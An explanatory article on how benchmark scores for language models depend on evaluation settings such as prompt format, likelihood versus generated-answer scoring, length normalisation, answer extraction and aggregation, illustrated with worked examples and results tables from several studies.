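# How evaluation settings change the benchmark scores of language models

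## How a benchmark score is produced

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions with reference answers and a rule for marking the model's answers. The score is most often the percentage of questions the model got right. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, customers use them to choose between models, and public leaderboards rank models by them. A program called an evaluation framework, or harness, produces the score. It writes a prompt for each question, gets a response from the model, extracts the final answer from the response, and marks it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, maintains one of the best-known harnesses, the LM Evaluation Harness.

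The evaluator makes choices at each of those steps, and these choices can change the score substantially. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 0.637 on the knowledge test MMLU under one framework and 0.488 under another, with the same questions, according to *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a blog post by Hugging Face, which runs the leaderboard.

### What comes out of a language model

A language model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. For the text so far, it computes one raw number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. An evaluator has only these probabilities to work with and can use them in two ways.

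One way to produce a benchmark score starts with computing the probability the model assigns to a given piece of text. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers soon become too small for a computer to handle well, so programs add logarithms instead. If the model gives the first token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.5 and the second a probability of 0.2, the answer has a probability of 0.1 and a log-probability of (−0.69) + (−1.61) = −2.30. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and values closer to zero mean the text is more probable.

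The other way is to have the model generate text. The program picks a next token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating this until it reaches a stop condition or length limit. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which are usually adjusted first. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so values below 1 shift probability towards the likeliest tokens and values above 1 make the probabilities more even. (Temperature 0 is shorthand for greedy decoding.) Top-k and top-p restrict the draw to the likeliest tokens. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka also lists the random seed, maximum output length, stop conditions, system prompt and chat template as things that can change a response.

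A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may follow a question with the answer or with more questions. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests and suitable replies, in a fixed conversation format with special markers where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. The chat template puts a prompt into that format. *Chat Templates*, a page of LM Evaluation Harness' documentation, shows one short prompt with and without the template. Without it, the model's answer comes after the word "Answer:" and a space, while with it, a marker that opens the model's turn replaces the space.

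Evaluators also often put a few solved questions, called few-shot examples, before the real one. A "5-shot" score comes from prompts with five of them. The examples mostly show the model what an answer should look like. In a made-up case from Hugging Face, a model ranks the right letter highest among the four options but would have written "Zygote" if left to answer freely. One or two examples make such an answer less likely. When the evaluator turns on a chat template, the LM Evaluation Harness by default presents each example as a separate exchange between user and model, but the evaluator can instead keep them all in one message.

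### Two questions, from dataset to score

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the whole procedure as a set of nested functions. For a model *m* the score is

S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

and the way to read it is from the inside out. D is the dataset, P turns its questions into prompts, I is inference (running the model on the prompts), E extracts and scores the answers, and A aggregates the marks into one number.

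This section follows two example questions through the process. The first is from MMLU and asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell. Option A is protein transporters called GLUT4, B is "only in the presence of insulin", C is hexokinase and D is another family of transporters. The correct answer is A. The second is an invented question in the style of the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K. It asks how much money a market stall keeps if it sells 12 jars of honey at $4 each and pays $30 for its pitch. The answer is 18.

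At the dataset stage, the evaluator decides which questions count. The paper on SecBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reports 47,910 questions, but only 3,000 were released. Berriche and colleagues could use just 661 of those in their audit, the multiple-choice ones in English. The dataset also fixes the reference answers, and some are wrong. In the same audit, an automated checker with web search reviewed 998 questions on which most models disagreed with the official answer, and found the official answer wrong in 238 (23.8%). Because these questions were picked for being suspicious, that percentage doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong overall.

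The evaluator then writes the prompt. For the glucose question, the evaluator chooses whether to name the subject first, whether to write "Question:" in front, how to list the options, how many solved examples to include and in what order, and whether to apply the chat template or a system instruction. The honey question involves most of the same choices, and the evaluator also decides whether to ask for step-by-step working and whether to require the final number in a fixed place. GSM8K's solutions put the number after four hash signs, and a prompt can ask the model to do the same.

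At the inference stage, the evaluator can score the glucose question in two ways because it has a closed list of options. In likelihood scoring, the model writes nothing, and the option with the highest probability counts as its answer. The evaluator can compare either the four letters or the full text of the four answers. Comparing the full text puts long answers at a disadvantage because their scores add up more negative log-probabilities, so the evaluator may apply length normalisation, which divides each option's total log-probability by its length in tokens or bytes. In generation scoring, the model writes its answer, and the honey question requires this method because it has no options to compare. For generation scoring, the evaluator also chooses the decoding method, the generation cap (the most tokens the model may write) and any stop sequences, which are strings that end the output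 when they appear.

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) draws on three years of building the LM Evaluation Harness. It finds likelihood scoring useful for small models and base models, which may assign a high probability to the correct answer without being able to reply properly. But many companies that sell access to their models reveal few or no log-probabilities, so outsiders can only use generation to score those models.

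Suppose the model replies that 12 jars at $4 is 48, and that after the 30 for the pitch the stall keeps $18.00. The answer is correct, but a program needs an extraction rule to find it in the text. A rule that takes the last number finds 18.00, one that looks for a number after four hash signs finds nothing, and one that takes the first number after the word "is" finds 48. If the rule finds 18.00, the program still has to drop the dollar sign and turn 18.00 into 18 (text normalisation) before comparing it with the reference. A metric such as exact match then gives 1 or 0. The glucose question has the same problem if the model writes its answer, since a reply might name GLUT4 and never mention the letter A. Likelihood scoring avoids this problem because there is no text to search.

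If the rule finds no answer in an output, the output is an invalid response, and the evaluator has to decide how to handle it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, the rule finds an answer in 90 of the outputs, and 72 of those answers are right. Counting the 10 invalid responses as wrong penalises the model for them and gives a score of 72%, while leaving them out gives 80%.

The last step is to combine the results for individual questions into one score. In Raschka's example, 14,000 correct answers out of 16,000 give an accuracy of 87.5%. But MMLU has 57 subjects of very different sizes, and an evaluator could instead calculate the accuracy for each subject and average those. A subject with a hundred questions would then count as much as one with fifteen hundred. Biderman and colleagues consider the average over questions the correct one for MMLU. They say the choice shifts results by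 several points and that papers often don't state which average they used.

Berriche and colleagues reduce the settings to nine fields, grouped by stage. The prompt stage includes the prompt template and the chat formatting. The inference stage includes the decoding method, the maximum number of new tokens and the stop sequences. The extraction and scoring stage includes the extraction rule, the scoring rule and the policy on what to divide by. The aggregation stage includes only the aggregation rule. A configuration specifies all nine fields, and a score belongs to a model under a given configuration.

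### Re-scoring and re-generation

Each function in the formula uses only the output of the function nested inside it. An evaluator who has saved the model's outputs can therefore change the extraction rule, the denominator, or the average and compute a new score without running the model again. This is called re-scoring. Because the saved text stays the same, any difference in the score comes from the change in scoring. For example, the same honey reply is right under the last-number rule and wrong under the hash-sign rule.

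Changing a prompt or an inference setting requires re-generation, in which the model answers again, and this makes the comparison harder to interpret. For instance, if the generation cap is raised, a reply that used to break off may now reach its final number, which is the effect the evaluator wanted to measure. The reply may also continue past the answer and mention other numbers, and the last-number rule will then extract one of those. The difference in score combines both effects. It is still the true effect of raising the cap with that extraction rule, but it could be different with another rule.

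The text can also change for reasons unrelated to the setting, even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) sent one prompt to Qwen3-8B under greedy decoding, first alone and then in batches with other prompts. In a batch of eight identical copies, the output departed from the original at the 58th token. Verma's explanation, which the experiment did not test directly, is that batching alters tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic, which can be enough to swap two nearly tied candidate tokens. The rest of the text then diverges. A later repeat of the experiment on the same model produced no divergence, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

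Repeated runs probably differ very little in score, so long as the software stays the same. Verma found that they gave different text for about 0.9% of prompts. The book also contains two sweeps that both ran Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions with a cap of 512 tokens. They scored 92.04% and 91.96%, a difference of one question. Swapping the component that computes attention, a core operation inside the model, changed the text on about half of 256 prompts, and the scores were 90.2% and 92.6%. Noise of that size could easily explain a lead of one or two points, but not a shift of forty.

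Likelihood scoring produces no text to re-score, so comparing it with generation scoring requires running the same questions both ways. Berriche and colleagues call this paired evaluation.

### The benchmarks and two sets of experiments

Most of the evidence on how settings move scores involves a handful of benchmarks:

- MMLU has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, in 57 subjects.
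- GSM8K has grade-school word problems, each with a single number as its answer.
- MATH has problems from mathematics competitions, where the answer may be a fraction, a root or a whole expression.
- DROP asks questions about a passage that take some counting, adding or comparing to answer.
- HellaSwag gives the start of a short description and four possible endings, and the model has to find the sensible one.
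- TruthfulQA asks questions that many people get wrong because of a common myth or misconception.
- RedSage-Bench has 30,000 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity and comes from *RedSage* (2026), the paper on a cybersecurity model of the same name.

Two works from 2026 vary the settings systematically, and they go about it differently.

Berriche and colleagues audited eight existing cybersecurity benchmarks, which contain 23 tasks and 48,662 questions, over 60% of them from RedSage-Bench. They ran ten models: two commercial models (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), four general models with downloadable weights (Gemma-4, Qwen3.6, Llama-3.3 and GPT-OSS), and four cybersecurity specialists (Primus-Nemotron, Primus-Merged, Foundation-Sec and RedSage-Qwen3). For each benchmark, the team compared the procedure in the documentation with the procedure in the released code, noted where the two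 disagreed, and changed one field at a time where they could. They found 15 recurring ways in which the procedure can change a score without any change in the model's ability. They then re-ran everything under their own harness, which standardises the nine fields as far as each benchmark allows and uses GPT-5.4 to read and grade the answers. Because GPT-5.4 was also one of the models tested, they had Sonnet 4.6 re-grade the other nine models, and the two graders agreed on 99.6% of verdicts.

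The study is careful but has limits. It covers only cybersecurity, and the team did not test whether the same faults occur elsewhere. They also did not measure how much scores vary when a model answers the same questions again. Some benchmarks came without a prompt or a scoring program, so the team had to reconstruct part of the "original" procedure. Where they could not isolate the effect of a setting, they compared the affected model with the median of the unaffected ones, which assumes that it would otherwise have scored about as well as they did. The most striking numbers are maximums. For example, the largest gap between two extraction rules was 79.7 points, while the median among the affected models was 1.3.

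Verma instead built the comparisons from scratch. Each experiment uses an open model, usually Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B (8 and 14 billion parameters, small by current standards), and changes only one thing, such as the generation cap, the extraction rule or the order of the few-shot examples. This makes cause and effect much easier to see than in an audit of other people's code, but it also makes the results narrow, and many of them come from a single run on a single model. When Verma repeated five headline results that looked at risk of false precision, two held up, one grew, one shrank, and the exact counts in the fifth did not reproduce. Verma also ran some experiments on a second and third model family, and the size of an effect could change a great deal between families. The book comes without code or raw outputs, so nobody else can re-score its answers under a different rule.

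## Scoring by the likelihood of each answer option

Evaluators who use likelihood scoring must decide which probabilities to compare. They commonly use four rules, which can lead to different answers from the same model on the same question.

### The four rules

Let x be the prompt, and let an answer option consist of m tokens, a₁ to aₘ, with a total length of B bytes. (In ordinary English text, one character is one byte.) Each rule scores every option, and the highest-scoring option counts as the model's answer.

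- The letter rule needs a prompt that lists the options with letters in front of them. The score is log P(letter | x), the log-probability that the option's letter comes next.
- The raw sum is the log-probability of the option's full text: L = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log P(aₘ | x, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁).
- The token rule divides that sum by the number of tokens: L / m.
- The byte rule divides it by the number of bytes: L / B.

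The LM Evaluation Harness reports accuracy under the raw sum as "acc" and accuracy under the byte rule as "acc_norm", so a single run can give a model two different accuracies.

The letter rule needs the least computation, because one run of the model gives the probabilities of all the letters. The other rules may need one run for each option. But with the letter rule, a letter in the list of options can be a different token from the same letter when it is scored as an answer. Most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, use one token for an "A" at the start of a line and another for an "A" after a space. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating base models, puts a space before each letter in the list so that it is the same token as the letter scored after "Answer:".

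### Why length matters

Log-probabilities are never above zero, so an extra token can never raise their raw sum, and long options are at a disadvantage whether or not they are right. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a paper on an Italian benchmark, gives the example of a question where one option is "Intubate the patient" and another describes in fourteen words where to place a chest drain. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) plots the same pattern on HellaSwag, where the total log-likelihood falls as the text gets longer.

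Dividing by length is meant to remove this disadvantage, but the result depends on how the evaluator measures length. Here is an invented question with three options:

| Option | Tokens | Bytes | Raw sum | Sum per token | Sum per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 8 | −2.0 | −1.00 | −0.25 |
| Y | 5 | 15 | −3.0 | −0.60 | −0.20 |
| Z | 4 | 32 | −3.2 | −0.80 | −0.10 |

The option with the score closest to zero is chosen, so the answer is X under the raw sum, Y under the token rule and Z under the byte rule. If Z is correct, the model gets the question right only under the byte rule, even though it assigns X more than three times the probability of Z. Y and Z swap order between the token and byte rules because their tokens differ in length. Tokenizers usually keep common words whole and split rare ones, so an option full of rare words has many short tokens.

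The token rule therefore also depends on the tokenizer. Suppose a second model assigns the same probability to each of X, Y and Z as a whole, but its tokenizer splits X into four tokens instead of two. X now scores −0.50 per token and beats Y, so the two models give different answers. EleutherAI's blog post *multiple choice normalization* explains that the harness omits the token rule and uses bytes because of this dependence.

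EleutherAI's objection still stands because, as the example shows, the ranking of the options can depend on the tokenizer. Gu and colleagues consider the objection irrelevant because the scores only have to rank the options for one model, whose tokenizer stays the same. They have a better point about the byte rule, which can be just as arbitrary. On BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions, "yes" has one more letter than "no". If a model gives "yes" a log-probability of −0.75 and "no" one of −0.65, "no" is more probable. But dividing by the number of letters gives −0.25 for "yes" and −0.325 for "no", so "yes" scores higher. The byte rule gave the best BoolQ score for nearly half of the 15 models they tested, and they attribute this to the difference in length.

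### Four rules on four models

Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Metrics*, measured how much the choice of rule matters. They ran Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) on four benchmarks, with the same prompt design throughout and no solved examples. For the letter rule they used OpenCompass, another evaluation framework, and for the other three they used the LM Evaluation Harness. The benchmarks were HellaSwag, MMLU, MedQA (questions from medical board exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). All four models date from 2023 and are weak by current standards, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the arithmetic behind them hasn't changed. These are the results for two of the models, in per cent:

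| Model and rule | HellaSwag | MedQA | MMLU | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, letter | 78.9 | 24.0 | 61.8 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B, raw sum | 61.2 | 42.9 | 58.2 | 54.0 |
| Mistral-7B, per token | 80.0 | 39.8 | 54.1 | 56.2 |
| Mistral-7B, per byte | 81.0 | 38.3 | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama2-70B, letter | 82.3 | 25.1 | 66.5 | 61.2 |
| Llama2-70B, raw sum | 64.8 | 50.8 | 65.8 | 65.4 |
| Llama2-70B, per token | 82.8 | 47.1 | 62.8 | 63.6 |
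| Llama2-70B, per byte | 83.8 | 47.0 | 61.4 | 60.6 |

Llama2-70B scores 19 points higher on HellaSwag under the byte rule than under the raw sum. Its MedQA score rises from 25.1 under the letter rule to 50.8 under the raw sum. On OpenBookQA, the rule also changes which model comes first. Mistral-7B leads by 3.4 points under the letter rule, but Llama2-70B leads by 11.4 under the raw sum.

The numbers here come from the paper's results table, which its text sometimes contradicts. The text describes Llama2-70B as the best model in every case, which is wrong for OpenBookQA under the letter rule. It also gives Mistral-7B's range on MMLU as 61.4 to 65.8, but those are two of Llama2-70B's scores, and Mistral-7B's range is 52.5 to 61.8. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the raw sum favours longer or shorter options. It favours shorter ones, according to both the arithmetic and the paper's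 analysis of the HellaSwag questions that Mistral-7B got wrong.

The MedQA scores call for some caution because they may reflect a fault in the set-up. Under the letter rule, all four models scored between 22.9 and 25.1, little better than guessing among the five options in the paper's sample question. Trouble with answering by letter can't fully explain these low scores, since Llama2-70B scored 66.5 on MMLU under the same rule.

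Dividing an answer option's log-likelihood by its length in bytes instead of tokens changed scores by at most 3 points for any model on any benchmark. Dividing by length at all had a much larger effect. It raised every model's score on HellaSwag but lowered every model's score on MMLU and MedQA.

A likely reason for the losses on MMLU is that the prompt already contained the options. The harness scored each option's letter together with its text, for example "(D)" and then the whole of answer D. Once the letter is in place, the rest can mostly be copied from the prompt, so each further token is nearly certain and adds almost nothing to the sum. Suppose a ten-token option has a sum of −1.0 and a twenty-token option has a sum of −1.2. The shorter option is more probable, but dividing by length gives −0.10 and −0.06, so the longer option scores higher. Dividing by length therefore creates a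 bias toward longer options, when the raw sum had very little length bias.

Length normalisation can also favour longer answers when the options aren't in the prompt, because the later tokens of a phrase are often easy to predict from the earlier ones. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (ICML 2026) finds that length normalisation frequently over-corrects and favours longer answers. It proposes "Bayesian accuracy", which computes the probability of each option given an explicit assumption about how likely answers of each length are. This requires no extra runs of the model, and across the benchmarks in the paper it showed less length bias than either the raw sum or the normalised score.

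### Competition between wordings

Even among options of equal length, the most probable text may not be the answer with the highest total probability across all its wordings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". Only "whirlpool bath" makes sense, but a capable model will give much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. Because the probabilities of all possible continuations sum to 1, this leaves less for "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" may score higher. In another example from the paper, GPT-3 picks "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but picks "Canada" when "U.S. of A." replaces "USA".

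Their remedy is to ask how much the question raises the probability of an option. The score is

log P(a | x) − log P(a | x₀)

where x₀ is a short neutral text such as "? the answer is:". This is a form of pointwise mutual information, or PMI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "puddle" has a probability of 0.02 after the question and 0.01 after the neutral text, while "whirlpool bath" has 0.001 and 0.000001. The question makes "puddle" twice as likely and "whirlpool bath" a thousand times as likely, so "whirlpool bath" wins.

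Holtzman and colleagues compared this score with the raw sum and the token rule on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. PMI was best or tied for best on most of their 16 datasets at every model size, but its advantage varied a great deal between datasets. These are the scores for the largest GPT-3 model, without solved examples:

| Dataset | Raw sum | Per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
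| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

The best scoring rule differs between OpenBookQA and HellaSwag. Holtzman and colleagues explain the HellaSwag result by how the dataset was made. A language model generated the wrong endings, and many of them would be odd in any context. An ending's low probability regardless of context is therefore useful evidence that it is wrong, and PMI cancels that evidence. Gu and colleagues later found the same pattern in 15 other models, with PMI best on OpenBookQA and the byte rule best on HellaSwag for every model.

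It is less clear that the raw sum does worse mainly because wordings compete. Holtzman and colleagues tested this on COPA, a set of cause-and-effect questions, by reversing each question so that the model scored one fixed sentence after each possible answer. Wordings can't compete when there is only one text to score, so if competition were the main problem, the raw sum should do better on the reversed questions. It did better for four of the eight model sizes, tied for one and did worse for three, including the largest (83.6 against 85.2). PMI beat the raw sum on the original questions for seven of the eight sizes, so it usually helps, but the test doesn't establish why.

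Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, derived a limit on how much competition from other wordings can affect the result. Those wordings can have taken at most the probability left over after summing all the listed options. If that remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two options, it can't change the answer. With 0.55 for "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 for "puddle", the remainder is 0.10. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be only 0.45.

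Listing the options in the prompt is an easy way to reduce the probability that goes to other wordings, since the model can then see the exact wording of each option. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried this on six models with questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. With lettered options and one solved example, every model gave nearly all its probability to the listed options. If competition from other wordings were the main obstacle, accuracy should have risen too. It did for FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which were both trained further after the base stage. But two base models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, did best when they saw only the question, even though they gave the listed options the least probability in that condition.

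### With and without the options in the prompt

An evaluator has to choose whether the prompt includes the answer options. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question and "Answer:", and the program scores the text of each option separately, as if filling in a blank. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options, and the program compares the likelihoods of their letters. Only the multiple-choice format can properly handle "none of the above", because a cloze prompt doesn't include the other options.

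Gu and colleagues ran 15 base models in both formats on ten datasets, with five solved examples in each prompt. They chose a rule for the cloze scores dataset by dataset. These are some of the results for ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, and HellaSwag:

| Model | ARC-Challenge, letters | ARC-Challenge, cloze | HellaSwag, letters | HellaSwag, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 27.2 | 49.7 | 27.7 | 79.0 |
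| Llama2-7B | 52.6 | 54.2 | 41.4 | 78.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.6 | 59.6 | 71.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 79.3 | 57.1 | 63.8 | 81.8 |

Falcon-7B scores close to chance (25%) when it has to answer by letter. On the easier questions of ARC-Easy, it scored 25.3 by letter and 80.6 in the cloze format, so it could identify most of the correct answers but couldn't match them to letters. Stronger models score higher by letter on ARC-Challenge, where Llama3-70B scored 93.7 by letter and 69.0 in the cloze format.

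Pimentel and colleagues report a HellaSwag score of 74.0 for Llama2-7B under the letter rule without any solved examples, while Gu and colleagues got 41.4 with five. Differences in prompts and question samples could explain some of that gap, but probably not all 33 points. OpenCompass may have compared more than the letters on HellaSwag, which would also explain why its scores are so close to the length-normalised ones.

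Gu and colleagues also tested OLMo-7B-0424, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, on MMLU at successive stages of its training. Until about 400 billion tokens of training text, its letter scores were no better than chance, while its cloze scores were already improving. After that, the letter scores overtook the cloze scores, which levelled off. Using only one of the two formats would have hidden either the early learning or most of the later gains.

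HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun-like blank refers to, are exceptions. Even the strongest models did better on them in the cloze format. Gu and colleagues point out that both tasks amount to finding the most natural continuation of a text, which base models learn to do in training.

A mixture of the two formats, which Biderman and colleagues call "hybrid", lists the options in the prompt but scores their full texts. The LM Evaluation Harness used it for MMLU before version 0.4.0, which is one reason MMLU scores differed between implementations. When Biderman and colleagues tested models on MMLU without solved examples, Mistral-7B scored 48.3 in the hybrid format and 58.6 by letter. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older and weaker model, scored higher in the hybrid format, with 27.6 compared with 24.5 by letter.

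Gu and colleagues propose running every base model in both formats and keeping the higher score. They argue that a weak model's letter score and a strong model's cloze score both understate what the model can do. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later generation of OLMo models, follows this practice. Keeping the higher score makes weak and strong models easier to compare, but it can mean comparing one model's cloze score with another's letter score. On ARC-Challenge, Llama2-7B gets its cloze score of 54.2 and Llama2-13B gets its letter score of 67.3, a gap of 13.1 points. The gap is only 2.0 between the two cloze scores and 14.7 between the two letter scores. Part of the larger model's lead may come from being better at the multiple-choice format rather than from knowing more science. Gu and colleagues mark which scores come from letters, and readers need those marks to interpret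 such a gap.

For instruction-tuned models, Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend putting lettered options in the prompt and comparing the likelihoods of the letters without a PMI correction, which generally lowered the accuracy of the strongest models in their tests. For base models, they recommend leaving the options out and applying a correction. Gu and colleagues' results suggest that the advice for base models is now too simple, because the base models Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B all did much better on ARC-Challenge when scored by letter.

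## Scoring a written answer instead of the likelihoods

The same model often gives different answers to the same multiple-choice questions under generation scoring and likelihood scoring. Its scores can differ by a fraction of a point or by more than fifty points.

### How the modes disagree on one question

Take the glucose question again, where the correct answer is A. Suppose the prompt ends with the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model gives the next token these invented probabilities:

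| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| The | 0.900 |
| Sure | 0.060 |
| B | 0.020 |
| A | 0.010 |
| C | 0.004 |
| D | 0.003 |

The letter rule ignores the first two rows and chooses B. Under greedy decoding, the model writes "The", continues with "correct answer is", and then gives A a probability of, say, 0.95. Generation scoring marks the question right, and likelihood scoring marks it wrong.

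The letter rule goes wrong here because it covers only the replies that start with a letter. The full probability that a reply names A is a sum over all the ways the reply could open:

P(reply names A | x) = Σₒ P(o | x) · P(A | x, o)

Here x is the prompt and o is an opening, such as "The correct answer is" or nothing at all. The letter rule uses only the term with the empty opening, where the four letters together have 3.7% of the probability. If the evaluator rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, B gets 54%, which looks like moderate confidence in an answer the model would rarely write.

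Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, call this first-token misalignment. They also describe first-token misinterpretation, where the most probable first token is a letter but doesn't stand for an option. For example, a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C" counts as choosing option A under the letter rule, even though "A" is just an article there.

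Reasoning can make the two scores disagree for a different reason. A model may favour B at the first token but reach A after two hundred tokens of working. Both scores are accurate, since the likelihoods measure the model's immediate preference and the written answer shows what it concludes after working through the problem.

Instruction tuning makes a model's first token a worse guide to its answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B puts a probability of 0.995 on a single opening token on GSM8K, while the base model spreads its probability more widely. The tuned model solved the problems almost as often when forced to start with one of its less likely opening tokens, so its first token mostly reflects a habit of phrasing.

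### An answer with almost no probability

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published the probabilities behind a real failure in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. In their prompt, they quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the program compared the probabilities of those five numbers at the start of the reply.

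In their example, Qwen3-4B gave the token "A" a probability of 1.0 after rounding. The five numbers together had a probability of about five trillionths. The model's full reply was "A" followed by "50" on the next line, so it answered the quoted question before making its forecast. The program rescaled the five tiny probabilities and returned a forecast anyway, with no sign of a problem.

These forecasts were no better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.493 across three Qwen3 models. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance.) When Guo and colleagues began the model's reply for it with the words "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.615, which is still weak but better than chance.

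They recommend checking the "option mass", the total probability of the permitted answers' first tokens before any rescaling. An evaluator can compute it for any benchmark because it requires no reference answers. They treat a median below one half as a warning sign. In the invented example above, the option mass is 0.037.

The ranking among very improbable tokens can still carry information, though only a test against the correct answers will show whether it does. Guo and colleagues also examined lm-polygraph, a software library that estimates a model's confidence by asking the model whether its own answer is true. On 500 MMLU questions, the tokens "True" and "False" had a median mass of about one ten-billionth or less on the Qwen3 models, yet comparing the two still gave an AUC of 0.660.

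### Verma's four configurations

Verma measured what this can do to a benchmark score. The experiment ran Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions with the same weights throughout and changed the prompt and the scoring:

| Prompt and scoring | Score |
|---|---|
| Chat template, no solved examples, generated answer | 77.20 |
| Chat template, five solved examples, generated answer | 75.20 |
| Raw prompt, five solved examples, likelihood of the options | 75.80 |
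| Chat template, likelihood of the letters at the first position | 21.10 |

With five solved examples, generation and likelihood scoring give results 0.6 points apart, a difference of six questions. So likelihood scoring by itself did not noticeably lower this model's score. The 56-point drop came from combining letter scoring with a chat template.

Verma attributes the collapse to a mismatch between the scorer and the chat template. The scorer used the letters' probabilities at the first position of the reply, but under the chat template the answer letter didn't reliably appear there. None of the four configurations changed the scoring position, so the experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, but it is consistent with the other three scores and the examples above.

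The score of 21.10 is also below the 25% that random guessing would average. On 1,000 four-option questions, the standard deviation of a random guesser's score is about 1.4 points, so 21.10 is nearly three standard deviations low. The scorer may have chosen the same letter nearly every time, which would give a score close to that letter's share of the answer key, but this is only a guess.

Verma repeated the comparison between generated answers and letter scoring with a chat template on two other model families. The gap was 12.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 on Mistral-7B. The plan for these runs specified 500 questions. If the runs used that many, the 1.6-point gap is eight questions, which could easily be noise.

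Why the gap differs so much between families is unknown. Verma lists four possible causes and tested none of them:

- where each chat template puts the expected answer
- how each tokenizer handles the answer letters
- how well calibrated the probabilities of the options are
- what the model learned in training after the base stage

A fifth possibility involves Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode that starts the reply with a block of reasoning. If that mode was on, the first token would be the start of that block on every question.

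### How often the first token and the written answer differ

The earliest detailed measurements are from 2024. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, asked six instruction-tuned models MMLU questions with an instruction to give only a single letter. They compared the most probable letter at the first token with the answer in the text, which a trained classifier extracted. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the two differ:

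| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama2-13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama2-70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

Switching modes changes a model's answers much more than it changes its accuracy. For every 1,000 questions, Llama2-7B gives different answers in the two modes on 514, but the number of correct answers differs by 61. On many of the 514 questions both answers are wrong, and on others the gains and losses cancel. Mistral-7B v0.2 scores almost the same in both modes but still gives different answers on one question in ten, so close scores don't show that the modes give the same answers.

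Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch but didn't remove it. Wang and colleagues tried several on OpinionQA, a set of survey questions, where the mismatch for Llama2-7B reached 66.2%. Showing Llama2-70B an example of the desired format that ended with "Answer: C" led the first-token rule to choose C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under an instruction to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

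Refusals can shift the comparison the other way. Llama2-7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, so it failed that subject completely when the evaluators scored its text. Likelihood scoring can't detect a refusal unless refusing is one of the options, so the model still scored points on the subject under that method. Whether a refusal should count as a wrong answer depends on what the evaluator wants to measure.

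*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2 models always open with a space token and Gemma-7B usually opens with "Answer:", so the answer letter is the second or third token. Gemma-7B's MMLU score was 30.2 using first-token likelihoods and 50.8 using its written answers. Taking the likelihoods at the later position made the answers slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written ones.

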